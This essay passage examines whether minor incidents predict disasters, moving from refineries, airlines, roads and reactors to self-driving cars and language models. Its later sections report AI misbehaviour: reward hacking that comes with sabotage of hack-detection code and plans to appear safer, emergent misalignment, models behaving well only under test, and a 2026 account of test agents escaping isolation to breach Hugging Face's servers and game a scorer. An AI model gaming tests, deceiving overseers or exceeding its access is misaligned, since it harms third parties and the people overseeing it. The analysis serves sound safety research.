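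- In December 2009, the crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, reacted late when oil and gas entered a well. Mud and hydrocarbons reached the rig floor but did not ignite, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote up the lessons but did not effectively communicate them beyond the North Sea.
- A little over a month before the disaster, the Deepwater Horizon's operators responded late to a "kick", an unexpected inflow of oil or gas that can precede a blowout. BP investigated, but Transocean apparently changed nothing as a result.

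Both disasters are good evidence against using injury rates to measure explosion risk, but weaker evidence that releases and kicks predict disasters. Other refineries and rigs may have had as many releases and kicks without a disaster, and accident investigators had no reason to count them.

The Chemical Safety Board called for separate process-safety indicators after Texas City, and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, responded with Recommended Practice 754, which has four tiers of indicators. The first covers larger releases of hazardous material and the second covers smaller ones. The third covers challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening, and the fourth covers how well a company runs its safeguards, such as whether it inspects equipment on time. The board's chairman welcomed the standard but wanted more emphasis on leading indicators.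 The board's final report on the blowout, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), lists kicks among possible real-time indicators.

The API's tiers form a pyramid like Heinrich's, except that every level concerns the same kind of hazard. This makes a connection between the levels more plausible, but it still needs testing.

### A test on airlines

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang ran such a test in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). For the major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, they compared each airline's rate of nonfatal events with its death risk, the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. To calculate death risk, they added up the fraction of passengers killed in each crash, so that a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as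 0.2, and divided the total by the number of flights.

If nonfatal events predicted deaths, the correlation would be positive.

| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a lower death risk. Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong?*, had already pointed out that the measure gets worse as minor events are removed. A comparison over time gave a similar result. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the major domestic airlines' rate of reported events doubled, while their passengers' death risk fell by two-thirds.

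Honest reporting could explain some of the negative correlation, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents. But serious accidents are hard to hide, so if reporting habits were the whole explanation, the correlation should be weaker for more severe events, and it is stronger.

Chance is a more likely explanation. Fatal crashes were so rare that an airline's death risk depended largely on luck. From 1987 to 1996, the large established airlines had 15 fatal accidents on domestic flights. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all these airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about an 11 percent chance of one doing as badly as USAir. If the airlines were equally safe, no indicator could have predicted which would crash.

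A rough calculation shows how little 15 accidents can establish. Suppose a regulator ranks airlines by nonfatal events and divides them into two groups with equal numbers of flights, and that flights in the group with more events really are twice as likely to have a fatal accident. About two-thirds of the accidents should then occur in that group. With 15 accidents, at least 12 would have to occur there before a statistician could rule out chance at the 5 percent level, which would happen only about one time in five. The regulator would need around 60 fatal accidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

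The study is therefore a strong argument against ranking airlines by raw incident counts, but it can't show that incidents contain no information about danger. Testing indicators also gets harder as an industry prevents more disasters, because there are fewer to test them against. MIT News cites Barnett's estimate that the worldwide risk of death on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.4 million in 2018–2022.

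### Weighting near-misses by their usual outcome

In *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett later tried a different approach, borrowed from the way a baseball team evaluated its players. He and three students examined roughly 5,000 incidents and accidents in American aviation from 1994 to 2008. They scored each event by the average outcome of similar past events, regardless of its own outcome. For example, if 2 percent of the worst runway incursions ended in a fatal collision that killed, on average, half the passengers on one airliner, each such incursion would score 0.01. Seven in a year would count as 0.07 of a crash that killed every passenger on an airliner, even if nobody had died.

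| Year | Actual death risk per flight | Adjusted death risk per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

Measured by deaths alone, flying was about 20 times safer in 1999 than in 1995. By the adjusted figures, it was slightly more dangerous in 1999, and passengers that year were lucky. The adjusted figures also change more smoothly than the death figures, as we would expect actual safety to.

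This resembles the NRC's scoring, except that it uses historical averages instead of a plant model, and it doesn't count a trivial event the same as a narrow escape. But the scores depend on judgement, as Barnett acknowledges. From 1994 to 2007 there were 199 runway incursions in category A, 297 in category B and 1,152 in category C, and one collision that killed every passenger on a commercial plane. If the analyst attributes that loss to category A alone, each category A incursion scores about 0.005 and each category C incursion scores zero, whereas spreading the loss equally over all incursions in the three categories gives each one a score of about 0.0006.

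Midair collisions were even harder to score, because no scheduled American airliner had one from 1994 to 2008, although there were 65 critical near-collisions. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only a collision rate above about 4.5 percent per critical event. Barnett asked whether anyone seriously believed the risk was zero, and the 2025 collision over the Potomac confirmed that it wasn't.

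To test whether the weights predict deaths, an analyst would have to set them using data from one period and check whether they predicted deaths in the next. The adjusted figures are not such a test.

### Near-crashes on the road

Road traffic has enough crashes for a better test. In naturalistic driving studies, researchers fit ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors and record their driving for months. The best-known early example is the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran for about a year. Analysts identified 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. In a near-crash, a driver had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision.

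There were thus about 11 near-crashes for each crash. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues used the data to test whether near-crashes could stand in for crashes. They found that the frequencies of the two were strongly related. Including near-crashes made their estimates of the danger of a behaviour such as distracted driving more precise, but the estimates tended to be too low.

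A regulator could still use an indicator that errs in a known direction. The study also avoids the reporting problem, because the cameras record every driver in the same way. But many of the 69 crashes were light contacts, so the study is much better evidence on whether near-crashes predict minor crashes than on whether they predict deaths.

### Extrapolating from near-collisions to collisions

Traffic engineers also try to estimate the number of collisions at a junction without waiting for any to happen. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

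A small example with invented figures shows how it works.

1. The engineer chooses a measure of closeness that reaches a fixed value in a collision. A common choice is the gap between one car leaving a spot and another car on a crossing path arriving there. At a gap of zero they collide.
2. A camera films the junction for 200 hours, and the engineer keeps only the encounters below a threshold, here one second. Longer gaps reflect ordinary driving and would distort the result.
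3. The engineer counts how quickly encounters become rarer as the gap shrinks, and fits a curve to the pattern.
4. The engineer extends the curve to a gap of zero.

| Gap shorter than | Encounters in 200 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | Counted |
| 0.75 seconds | 100 | Counted |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 | Counted |
| 0.25 seconds | 1 | Extrapolated |
| 0 (collision) | 0.1 | Extrapolated |

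Each quarter of a second reduces the count tenfold, so the engineer expects 0.1 collisions in 200 hours. If the junction is busy for 4,000 hours a year, that means two collisions a year, although the camera recorded none.

Real data rarely fall so evenly, so engineers often use a more flexible curve called the generalised Pareto distribution. Among the encounters below the threshold, the share that beat it by more than *d* seconds is

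(1 + ξ*d*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets how fast the counts fall, and ξ determines whether the fall slows down or speeds up towards the extreme. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*d*/σ), which gives the constant tenfold drop in the table if σ is about 0.11 seconds.

The prediction depends heavily on ξ, which the engineer has to estimate from the rarest encounters. Suppose the camera had recorded 14 encounters under half a second instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A curve through the three counts would then predict about 11 collisions a year. With 7 encounters, it would predict one every eight years. Engineers reduce this uncertainty, but can't remove it, by fitting the curve to every recorded gap and filming for longer.

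In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006), Songchitruksa and Tarko tried the method on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They found a promising relationship between their estimates and the crash records, but the estimates had large margins of error because they had observed each junction only briefly.

The method also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near-collision. But drivers who nearly collide have usually seen each other and braked, while a sleeping driver doesn't brake, so his collisions may not lie on the curve. More footage of alert drivers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

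### Four conditions for prediction

These cases point to the same few requirements, which a simple model makes explicit. Let *m* be the true number of minor events of one kind in a year, *q* the probability that such an event develops into a disaster, and *u* the yearly rate of disasters that arrive without any such event. The expected number of disasters is

*D* = *q* × *m* + *u*.

The regulator sees only the reports, *R* = *r* × *m*, where *r* is the reporting rate. Substituting for *m* gives

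*D* = (*q*/*r*) × *R* + *u*.

Reports are a good guide to disasters only if four things are true.

The minor events must share a causal path with the disaster, so that *q* is greater than zero. At Texas City, the *q* between falls and explosions was practically zero, so a declining injury rate did not measure the risk of an explosion.

The ratio of disasters to minor events, *q*, must also be stable. On US airlines, reported events doubled while death risk fell to a third, so the death risk per reported event fell to a sixth. A forecast of deaths in the mid-1980s based on the old ratio would have been six times too high.

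Better reporting may explain part of that change, so *r* must also be stable. Otherwise a rise in reports may reflect only growing trust, as it can in aviation.

Finally, few disasters should occur without precursors, so *u* must be small compared with *q* × *m*. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 200 minor events a year, half of all that occur, and 1 minor event in 10,000 becomes a disaster. Minor events then lead to 0.04 disasters a year. If *u* is 0.01, halving the minor events cuts the total risk from 0.05 to 0.03, or by 40 percent. If *u* is 0.04, the same reduction in minor events cuts the total risk by only 25 percent, though reports fall by half in both cases.

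An agency that scores events individually can relax the second condition, because it estimates a separate *q* for each event. The reliability of the result then depends on the model or the historical averages used to produce the scores.

### A checklist for regulators

A regulator can check each condition before it relies on an indicator.

| Condition | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
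| Shared causal path | Trace past disasters and credible scenarios step by step, and look for the counted event among the steps | Preventing the event would have left the disaster unchanged |
| Stable ratio | Compare minor, moderate and severe events across several periods and operators | Minor events fall much faster than severe ones |
| Stable reporting | Compare reports with automatic records or with a second group of reporters | Reports change while the automatic count stays flat |
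| Few disasters without precursors | Search the records made before each past disaster, including disasters abroad | Many disasters had no earlier event of the counted kind |

The search in the last row should use a definition written in advance, to guard against hindsight. The regulator should also run the same search on operators that had no disaster, to see how often the supposed warning is a false alarm.

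If the indicator passes, the regulator can test it directly by setting the definition and any weights in advance, ranking operators by last year's events, and checking whether the ranking predicts next year's severe events better than a simple forecast based on each operator's size. Where disasters are too rare for this, the regulator can test one step at a time, checking whether minor events predict moderate ones and moderate ones predict severe ones. The NRC's review linking common causes in minor findings to later precursors was one such test. Success at the lower steps is encouraging, but the link to disasters may still fail, and there are no data to test it.

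### How nuclear power and aviation measure up

The case that minor events and disasters share a causal path is strongest in nuclear power, because analysts score each event by placing it on a modelled route to core damage. The corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse in 2002 showed that the model can omit a route. The ratio of the number of precursors to total risk is unstable, since two events made up most of a decade's risk, but scoring each event individually largely compensates for this. Legal duties and regular inspections have kept reporting fairly stable, though the inspection cuts that the NRC approved in 2026 could weaken it.

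The number of nuclear disasters that would occur without precursors is the hardest to estimate. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all of its power supplies. A large natural hazard can defeat several barriers at once, with no smaller failures beforehand. American power reactors have also had far too few core-damage accidents for anyone to test the scores against outcomes, so confidence in the scores depends mainly on the quality of the models.

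Aviation meets the conditions only for narrowly defined events. A runway incursion or a close encounter between two aircraft could clearly lead to a collision, whereas an airline's incident total also includes events that are very unlikely to lead to a fatal crash. Voluntary reports don't meet the condition of stable reporting because they depend on trust, but radar data does if the agency keeps the same definition of a close encounter. Some crashes will always lack such precursors. Barnett's classification of who was to blame for an event includes malicious individuals, and counting close encounters can't help predict that someone will deliberately destroy an aircraft.

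## Whether minor AI failures predict severe ones

Automated vehicles are a good first AI case for applying the four conditions for prediction, because California has required reports of their minor failures since 2014. Language models have no comparable record, so most evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers cause the failures.

### California's disengagement reports

When a company tests a self-driving car, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel and sometimes has to take over. California's rules counted a takeover as a *disengagement* if the car's technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Companies with testing permits had to report their disengagements and mileage to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year.

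The number of disengagements depended on how cautious the safety drivers were, which made it an unreliable precursor measure even though the driver is the last barrier before a crash. Suppose two companies test identical software over 10,000 miles, and each meets five dangerous situations. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The other tells them to wait until they are sure, and they do so 6 times. The second company appears about eight times safer, although its testing is more dangerous. The NRC had a similar problem with operators who shut reactors down early.

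The reports also left out much of the driving. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which commercial services need. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, gives Waymo's California total between 2023 and September 2025 as 61.5 million miles, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Any of those miles driven under Waymo's deployment permit were exempt. Driverless cars raised a further difficulty, because nobody is at the wheel to take over and the driving system can stay engaged while the car sits stranded in traffic.

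The DMV first tried to fix the measure. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed monthly reports in standard categories, covering even takeovers that later proved unnecessary in simulation. The companies objected that disengagements had no clear connection with safety. The department came to agree, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* dropped the requirement. The companies had an obvious interest in that outcome, but their criticism was sound. California DMV's own *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

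The rules that replaced them, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to report mileage and three narrower kinds of event.

| Event | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a driver, deployment |
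| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless testing, deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |

Hard braking is the closest of the three to a near-crash. A computer can detect it without anyone's judgement, and it could plausibly lead to a rear-end collision, the most common kind. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited in the Assembly's paper. But companies have to report hard braking only for test vehicles. The new rules therefore repeat part of the old mistake by exempting the commercial fleet from their most promising indicator.

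Separating system failures from cautious takeovers is a clear improvement over the old count, which gave them equal weight. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A tiny rounding discrepancy had caused the software to register, incorrectly, that the car was not where it should be. A shutdown like that is a precursor to a crash, whereas a nervous driver's takeover usually isn't.

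### What happened before the Cruise crash

In August 2023, driverless cars operated by Cruise in San Francisco blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. At that time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

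One crash can't establish whether the August incidents were precursors that the regulator underrated. The cars in August froze at intersections, whereas the October car moved when it should have stayed still. A repair that cured the freezing might well have left the pedestrian's injuries unchanged, and on that test the two failures don't share a causal path. Alternatively, both may have resulted from software that coped badly with unusual scenes, in which case the freezing did reveal something important.

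Halving the fleet was a limited remedy on either reading. It halved the number of chances for a crash, but every remaining car still ran the same software.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, collects reports of crashes rather than takeovers by human drivers. Its Standing General Order of 2021 covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving under set conditions, and *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed what companies must report.

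Companies now have five days to report any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needs towing. Lesser crashes of these systems go into a monthly report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something. The earlier version of the rule covered every crash in which the system was engaged at the time or in the preceding 30 seconds, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

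In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined commenters' requests to require reports of near-misses and successful automated interventions, citing the burden on companies. It added that, in its experience of thousands of reports, "fender bender" incidents were less likely to give it anything to act on. This fits the argument that a crash in which a stationary car is struck from behind reveals little about the car's software. However, NHTSA was judging which events help it find defects, not testing whether minor events predict worse ones. The amendment makes such a test harder because companies will no longer report some of the minor crashes an analyst would need.

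NHTSA also declined to collect mileage. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way of comparing companies, and can ask for mileage during an investigation. A defect investigator can start without mileage, because one alarming crash is enough to open an inquiry, but anyone who wants to know whether driving has become safer needs it. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems each year, whereas the Assembly's paper counted 927 in the most recent 12 months. If the number rises that far, it won't be possible to tell from the reports alone whether the cars became more dangerous or there were just more of them.

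The same paper's latest breakdown by severity shows that companies have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. California, Arizona and Texas account for 2,024 crashes of all kinds.

These numbers form a pyramid, as Heinrich's did, but there are far too few deaths at the top to estimate the ratio reliably. If deaths occur at random, two deaths are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the ratio of deaths to crashes in those three states could be anywhere from 1 in 8,400 to 1 in 280. Many of these crashes may also have been another driver's fault. By the calculation applied to airlines, it would take roughly 60 severe crashes to distinguish a company with twice the normal risk from the others, and so far there have been nine.

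California will soon hold mileage, braking events and crash reports for the same test fleets, so an analyst could check whether companies whose cars brake hard more often go on to have more injury crashes per mile. A positive result would support using hard braking as a leading indicator of injuries, though not yet of deaths.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. However, a developer can collect data on failures by running its own language model as often as it likes, whereas a reactor operator cannot repeat meltdowns to study them.

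Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts that ask for dangerous information and the model refuses every time. Millions of people may then send similar prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for information in such a test beyond the refusals themselves. A model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once has some small chance of succeeding on another attempt, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*. The developer can calculate this probability for a specific harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

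The researchers then applied extreme value theory, as traffic engineers do to near-collisions. They found that as the number of prompts *n* grows, the elicitation probability *p* of the most dangerous prompt expected among them rises in a regular way, with −log *p* shrinking as a power of *n*. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of *p* by three-quarters, from −8 to −6 to −4.5.

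| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the pattern predicts that the model would be fairly weak on at least one of the next 99,000.

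To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small sample and checked its forecast against a much larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 percent were. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these made up 34 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to every prompt.

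They also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, each for a different job or personality, and asked it two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A more useful test covered only questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the model more likely than not to choose badly. On those questions, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the simpler one, so the method lost much of its advantage in the cases where a developer would need it.

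This study is the best evidence that a small test can predict rare failures in AI. But the rare and common failures it compares are the same behaviour, so they share a cause by construction. The study does not address whether a mild kind of misbehaviour predicts a worse kind. It also used stand-ins for harmful answers. For chlorine gas, the researchers measured the chance of one particular sentence about household products, though a real attacker would need much more than that sentence.

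The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send later. The researchers checked forecasts up to a thousand times the original sample size. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### When training on one fault produces others

The best-known support for the claim that minor and severe misbehaviour share a cause is *Emergent Misalignment*, published by Betley and colleagues in February 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave essentially none. Training on the same kind of insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for it for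 a computer security class.

In the security-class comparison, both models learned to write flawed code, but only one became broadly misaligned. A regulator whose precursor rule simply counted security holes would have given them similar scores. The researchers trained the fault into the model deliberately, so they showed that such training can produce wider misbehaviour, not that a model that writes insecure code by mistake is likely to misbehave in other ways.

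Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust, citing work that found it in several families of models, even when the models were changed very little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data.

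Part of the disagreement may come from how strict each test was, since an effect that appears in only some runs can pass a lenient test but fail a strict one. The data differed too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that researchers have also produced the effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data.

The ten models in which the effect was not consistent should not reassure a regulator, because the 12-model study found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment. If the pattern continues, a good result from a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, and the ratio of severe to minor misbehaviour changes as the technology develops.

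In the study, models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of the performance on the task. A developer who checks the model at intervals during training may therefore get a usable warning.

The cause is unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three competing explanations. Training may strengthen a misaligned character that the model had already picked up, the model may infer a bad intention from the examples, or the effect may result from the training process itself. Researchers have found similar internal patterns in separately trained misaligned models, and suppressing a pattern found in one reduced misbehaviour in another. This supports a shared cause, but it doesn't establish that the same components produce the misbehaviour in each model.

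Apparent repairs to a model also need careful checking. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of the apparent cure came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three countermeasures that developers use in practice. All three reduced the rate of misbehaviour, but some of it still appeared when the prompt contained particular cues, including harmless ones. An inspector who tested such a model without the right cue would close the finding too soon.

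### From cheating on tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reports a stronger link between minor and severe misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program may instead make the test software exit before it can record a failure. Developers often see reward hacking and have tended to treat it as a nuisance.

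The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real coding exercises that Anthropic had used, chosen because the tricks worked on them. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear safer than it was.

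In this study, a minor failure that occurs in ordinary training came with a severe one, which is the kind of link a precursor rule depends on. The exercises were real, so the setup was closer to normal practice than training on deliberately insecure code. But the researchers had supplied the information about cheating and picked exercises vulnerable to it, and the sabotage took place in a test. We can't tell from the study how often ordinary reward hacking leads to sabotage, or whether an attempt would get past a company's other safeguards.

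Another result from the same study complicates the use of reward-hack counts to predict severe behaviour. The researchers repeated the training with an added line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Severe behaviour per reward hack therefore fell by a factor of between four and ten, a larger change than decades of engineering usually make to the equivalent ratio in aviation.

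Reward hacking can still be a reason to look more closely. If a developer finds a lot of it, an inspector could ask how the developer told the model to regard cheating and test directly for sabotage. The number of reward hacks alone is a poor basis for ranking developers.

### A new model every few months

The most general objection to precursor rules for AI is that the ratio of minor to severe failures changes. Reactors run for decades, so a failure rate from last year is a fair guide to this year's. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may be larger, have access to more tools, or have been trained differently. Data on the old model's minor failures could then be worthless for predicting the new model's severe ones.

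One reply is that AI failures also accumulate much faster. A developer can send a new model 100,000 prompts before release and re-estimate the failure rates, as Jones and colleagues did, and the model's many users soon supply more data. This works for frequent failures, but not for the ratio of minor to severe ones, because severe failures are too rare to recount for each model. A regulator could check whether the ratio held over several earlier generations and assume it will hold for the next, but that assumption is doubtful because emergent misalignment seems to grow with model size.

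### One flaw in every copy

Copies of a model are identical, so they can all fail at once. Suppose a city has 10,000 driverless cars, and on an average day each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting stuck. If the cars fail independently, about one gets stuck each day and few people notice. But a flaw that stops all 10,000 cars on a single day in 27 years could produce the same average, and a regulator counting stuck cars would see none until that day.

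Something like this happened on a smaller scale in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. California's new immobilisation reports must state whether several of a company's vehicles got stuck at the same time, which should help the DMV spot a shared flaw.

Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that rely on a second model to check the first. If each model misses 5 percent of dangerous actions and they fail independently, both will miss only 0.25 percent. But two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same 5 percent. Nuclear analysts similarly account for the chance that two diesel generators of the same make will fail together.

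One incident can expose a flaw shared by every copy of an AI system, and one update can remove it from all of them. Waymo's cars, for example, have received an update for traffic signals that have lost power. No airline could retrain all its pilots that quickly. Near-misses may therefore be more useful in AI than in aviation, provided that somebody investigates the first one and that it isn't already a disaster. They should be counted by flaw as well as by event. Whether a recurring failure is one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and for a shared flaw the answer could change a company's total a thousandfold.

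### Behaviour under test

A model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In the Anthropic study, the researchers gave the cheating model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved when using software tools to carry out tasks. The safety training hadn't covered those tasks, which explains the result without assuming that the model was deceiving its testers. A more capable model that recognised tests and adapted to them would be even harder to measure.

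If more dangerous models were also better at avoiding detection, recorded minor failures could fall while the risk of severe ones rose, as can happen at an airline whose staff are afraid to report incidents.

Developers can respond by monitoring what models do in real use, and Jones and colleagues suggest using such data to update their forecasts. But monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3 percent of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. This suggests that regulators need several independent sources of information, as aviation has, but no source would reliably catch a model that behaved well whenever it might be observed.

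### Attackers who give no warning

Accident counts are least useful for predicting deliberate harm. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Nobody could have predicted this from how often the cars got stuck on their own. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can choose a model with an excellent safety record, and may practise on a copy that no developer monitors.

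Attackers often need several attempts, and failed attempts can leave traces. A developer may notice that a user keeps rephrasing a forbidden request, or that a new way round the safeguards is spreading. These are precursors because someone has tested a barrier, but they are easy to miss if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts. The forecasting method also assumes that attackers don't adjust their prompts in response to what the model does.

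### Accidents, loss of control and misuse

The evidence is strongest for accidents. Hard braking and system failures in automated vehicles can plausibly lead to crashes, and machines can record them consistently. For language models, developers can forecast how often rare instances of a known failure will occur to within about a factor of ten. I think this evidence moderately supports using minor events to predict moderate harm. The support is weak for deaths and larger disasters, because the two reported deaths in automated vehicles are too few to establish a ratio of minor events to deaths.

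For **loss of control**, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't readily stop it, there is moderate evidence that some minor and severe misbehaviour share a cause, but very little evidence about how often minor misbehaviour leads to severe misbehaviour. Experiments suggest that the ratio between them can change several-fold with the wording of an instruction. The experiments also end when the system attempts the misbehaviour, so they don't measure how many barriers stood between the attempt and a catastrophe. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 happened outside the laboratory, so analysts can investigate which barriers failed.

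For misuse, the rating depends on what the regulator wants to predict. A developer can estimate fairly well how likely a model is to answer a dangerous request, if future requests resemble the test. But there is hardly any evidence that such estimates, or accident counts, predict when someone will mount a serious attack. That depends on the attacker's intentions, skills and materials, and police and intelligence agencies may know more about these than the developer does.

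## Scoring an AI near-miss: the 2026 agent breaches

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that can use tools and work through a long task without a person directing each step.) On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that gives dates for many of the smaller events leading up to the breach. With that record, an analyst can try to score the breach as the NRC scores a reactor event, and ask whether anyone should have foreseen it.

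### What happened in July

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (closed environments without direct internet access). To measure the models' full abilities, it left out the safeguards used in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent took most of the actions that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

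Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of them (22 percent) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to get clues about an automated scorer. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they wrongly assumed that the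 scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI, by contrast, describes their aim as finding solutions to the test online.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from one server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

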